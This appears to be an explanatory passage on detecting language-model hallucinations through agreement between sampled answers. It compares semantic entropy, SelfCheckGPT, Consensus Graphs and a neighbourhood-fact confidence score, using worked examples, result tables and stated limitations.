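| Dataset | EGKE | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | .791 | .783 | .782 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | .747 | .736 | .674 |
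| Natural Questions (web searches) | .766 | .752 | .739 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | .802 | .827 | .820 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | .860 | .862 | .817 |
| Average | .793 | .792 | .766 |

EGKE and semantic entropy are effectively tied. The researchers tried seven values of σ on these same datasets and kept the best one. At the next value, 0.2, EGKE's average falls to .769. Semantic entropy did better on arithmetic for all six models, perhaps because changing a number in a text hardly changes its embedding.

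For short answers, then, embeddings can largely replace an entailment model. But both can miss a single wrong answer given confidently. Sankalpana and colleagues say they are looking for answers that vary between samples, not for this kind of error.

### What people count as agreement

Automatic measures of agreement are useful only if they roughly match what a reader would call agreement. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,976 participants. Three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered 100 prompts ten times each. Half the prompts were questions about stories from CoQA, and half were requests that users had sent to chatbots. Participants rated how similar pairs of answers were in meaning on a six-point scale, with at least five people rating each pair.

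Cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder had a rank correlation of .75 with human ratings of answer pairs, compared with .74 for BLEU, .73 for ROUGE and .71 for BERTScore. The researchers then averaged each answer's similarity to the other nine, which gives the agreement score. Agreement scores computed with the sentence encoder had a correlation of .80 with those computed from human ratings.

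For pairs of answers from Llama, the encoder's correlation was .91 on the story questions but .70 on the real requests. For Mistral, it was only about .5 on both. The answers averaged 53 tokens, so the results may not apply to long texts.

The .80 correlation also supports using agreement to warn of errors more than using it to select an answer. It pools answers to all 100 prompts, so part of it reflects differences between prompts whose answers all match and prompts whose answers vary. Consensus selection ranks answers to the same prompt, and the correlation within a prompt could be much lower.

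Wu and colleagues treat consistency as separate from accuracy. Even a measure that perfectly matched human ratings of consistency would give ten copies of the same false answer the highest possible score.

### A central text with a claim of its own

An overall score for a long text doesn't show which part is wrong. Suppose five samples are biographies with ten claims each, and the similarity of two biographies is the share of claims they have in common. All five make claims 1 to 7. Sample A also makes claims 8 and 9, plus one that no other sample makes. Samples B and C make claim 8, samples D and E make claim 9, and each of these four adds two claims that no other sample makes.

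Sample A shares eight claims with every other sample, so its agreement score is .80. Each of the others shares eight claims with two samples and seven with the remaining two, so its score is .75. Consensus selection therefore returns A, including the one claim that appears only in A. This is better than returning any other sample, since each of those has two such claims, but choosing a whole text can't remove the one in A.

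Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check a text by comparing each sentence with 20 further samples generated from the same prompt. One variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample by BERTScore, averages the 20 similarities and subtracts the result from 1. Another asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, then averages the answers, counting "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0. A sentence therefore scores .75 if 15 of the 20 samples fail to support it.

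They tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. They report that the method detected false sentences considerably better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. A false sentence should get a high score if it appears in only one sample, but it gets a score near 0 if all 20 samples support it.

A true sentence can also look suspicious because the other samples don't mention its subject. The variant that uses an entailment model is especially prone to this because its formula ignores the "neutral" category. If the entailment model gives a sample a .95 chance of being neutral, .04 of contradicting the sentence and .01 of supporting it, the contradiction score is .04/(.04 + .01) = .80.

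Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each claim directly. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times. They computed semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions for each claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The method still fails if GPT-4 gives the same false answer each time.

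### Building a new text from the shared parts

In the example with five biographies, a program could keep every claim that at least three samples make. The result would contain only claims 1 to 9 and would be better supported than any of the samples. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called Consensus Graphs.

1. Draw five responses and line up their words with the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare protein sequences. The algorithm rewards matching words and penalises mismatches and gaps.
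2. Merge the stretches of text that all five responses share. The result is a graph in which each response is one path from start to end.
3. Between these shared stretches, have GPT-4.1 mini group wordings that mean the same thing, and keep the longest wording from each group.
4. Keep the parts that occur in at least a chosen share of the responses. A threshold of 0.3 means at least two of the five, and 0.5 means at least three.
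5. Join these parts and have GPT-4.1 mini correct the grammar, or abstain if only fragments remain.

The table shows results for biographies of 100 people written by Qwen 72B. A language model checked each claim against Wikipedia. The method in the second row uses BERTScore to choose the most central of the five responses, which is close to consensus selection.

| Method | Claims supported | Supported claims per text | Unsupported claims per text | Requests answered |
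|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single response | 68.1% | 19.2 | 8.5 | 96.6% |
| Most central response | 69.6% | 19.5 | 8.0 | 96.2% |
| Parts in at least two of five | 71.5% | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92.4% |
| Parts in at least three of five | 79.5% | 17.5 | 3.0 | 84.6% |

Choosing the most central response gained only 1.5 points. Keeping the parts that at least three responses shared gained 11.4 points and removed almost two thirds of the unsupported claims. With Llama 70B, the share of supported claims rose from 64.1 percent to 67.6 percent with the most central response and to 84.5 percent with the stricter graph. With OLMo 32B, it rose from 74.0 percent to 75.6 percent with the most central response and to 86.2 percent with the stricter graph.

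Some of this gain comes from abstaining. For people about whom the stricter graph produced no biography, only 20 percent of the claims in Qwen's responses were supported on average. A rough calculation suggests that leaving these people out accounts for about 60 percent of the 11.4-point gain, and dropping claims about the other people accounts for the rest.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the method on requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for references that support a false statement. Single responses from Qwen 72B answered 76 percent of these requests, and the stricter graph answered 11 percent. Invented references tend to differ between samples, so few reach the threshold. But a program that never answered would score perfectly, so this test doesn't show whether the method abstains only when it should.

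In one of their examples, a footballer's biography, the method would catch some errors but miss another. The five responses gave five different birth dates, all wrong, and the graph would drop all of them at either threshold. Four of the five also said, falsely, that the player started in Spartak Moscow's youth system, and the graph would keep that claim at either threshold.

The grouping step can also let through a detail that only one response contains. GPT-4.1 mini is instructed to treat two texts as equivalent if one contains all the information in the other, and the program then keeps the longer text. If two responses say that someone was born in Omsk and a third says "born in Omsk to a family of teachers", all three can appear to support the detail about the family.

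### Asking about related facts

The methods so far repeat the same prompt or ask about the claims in one answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, also ask about neighbouring facts, such as what a person is known for or where that person worked. They collected 2,000 facts about science, culture, society and sports, with about eight neighbouring questions for each. If p is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁, …, pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

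p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always answers the main question correctly, and answers three neighbouring questions correctly 90, 90 and 40 percent of the time, scores .69. If it always gets one of the neighbouring questions wrong, it scores 0.

The researchers then added misleading context to questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. In one test, the prompt included messages from other supposed AI agents, which gave a wrong answer or discussed a similar but irrelevant person. The table shows accuracy afterwards for the 35 percent of questions with the highest neighbourhood scores and the 35 percent with the lowest.

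| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 82.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 88.1% | 77.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81.3% | 71.4% |

Perfect agreement across 30 samples therefore didn't mean that an answer would stay the same when the context changed, and the neighbourhood score helped predict which answers would. In a separate pilot with Qwen3, misleading context reduced accuracy on 995 such questions from 100 to 33.8 percent. That is far below the figures in the table, so the pilot presumably used stronger interference. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually recovered some of the lost accuracy.

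Every answer in this experiment was correct at the start, so the experiment identifies fragile correct answers, not repeated wrong ones. Computing the score also requires the correct answers to the main question and its neighbours, which a user who needs help with the question doesn't have.

A version without an answer key might still expose some errors that every sample repeats. A model may give the same wrong explanation in every sample, that the northern summer is warm because the Earth is then closer to the Sun, yet correctly give early January when asked when the Earth is closest. A program could detect this contradiction without knowing what causes the seasons. Xu and colleagues did not test such a method.
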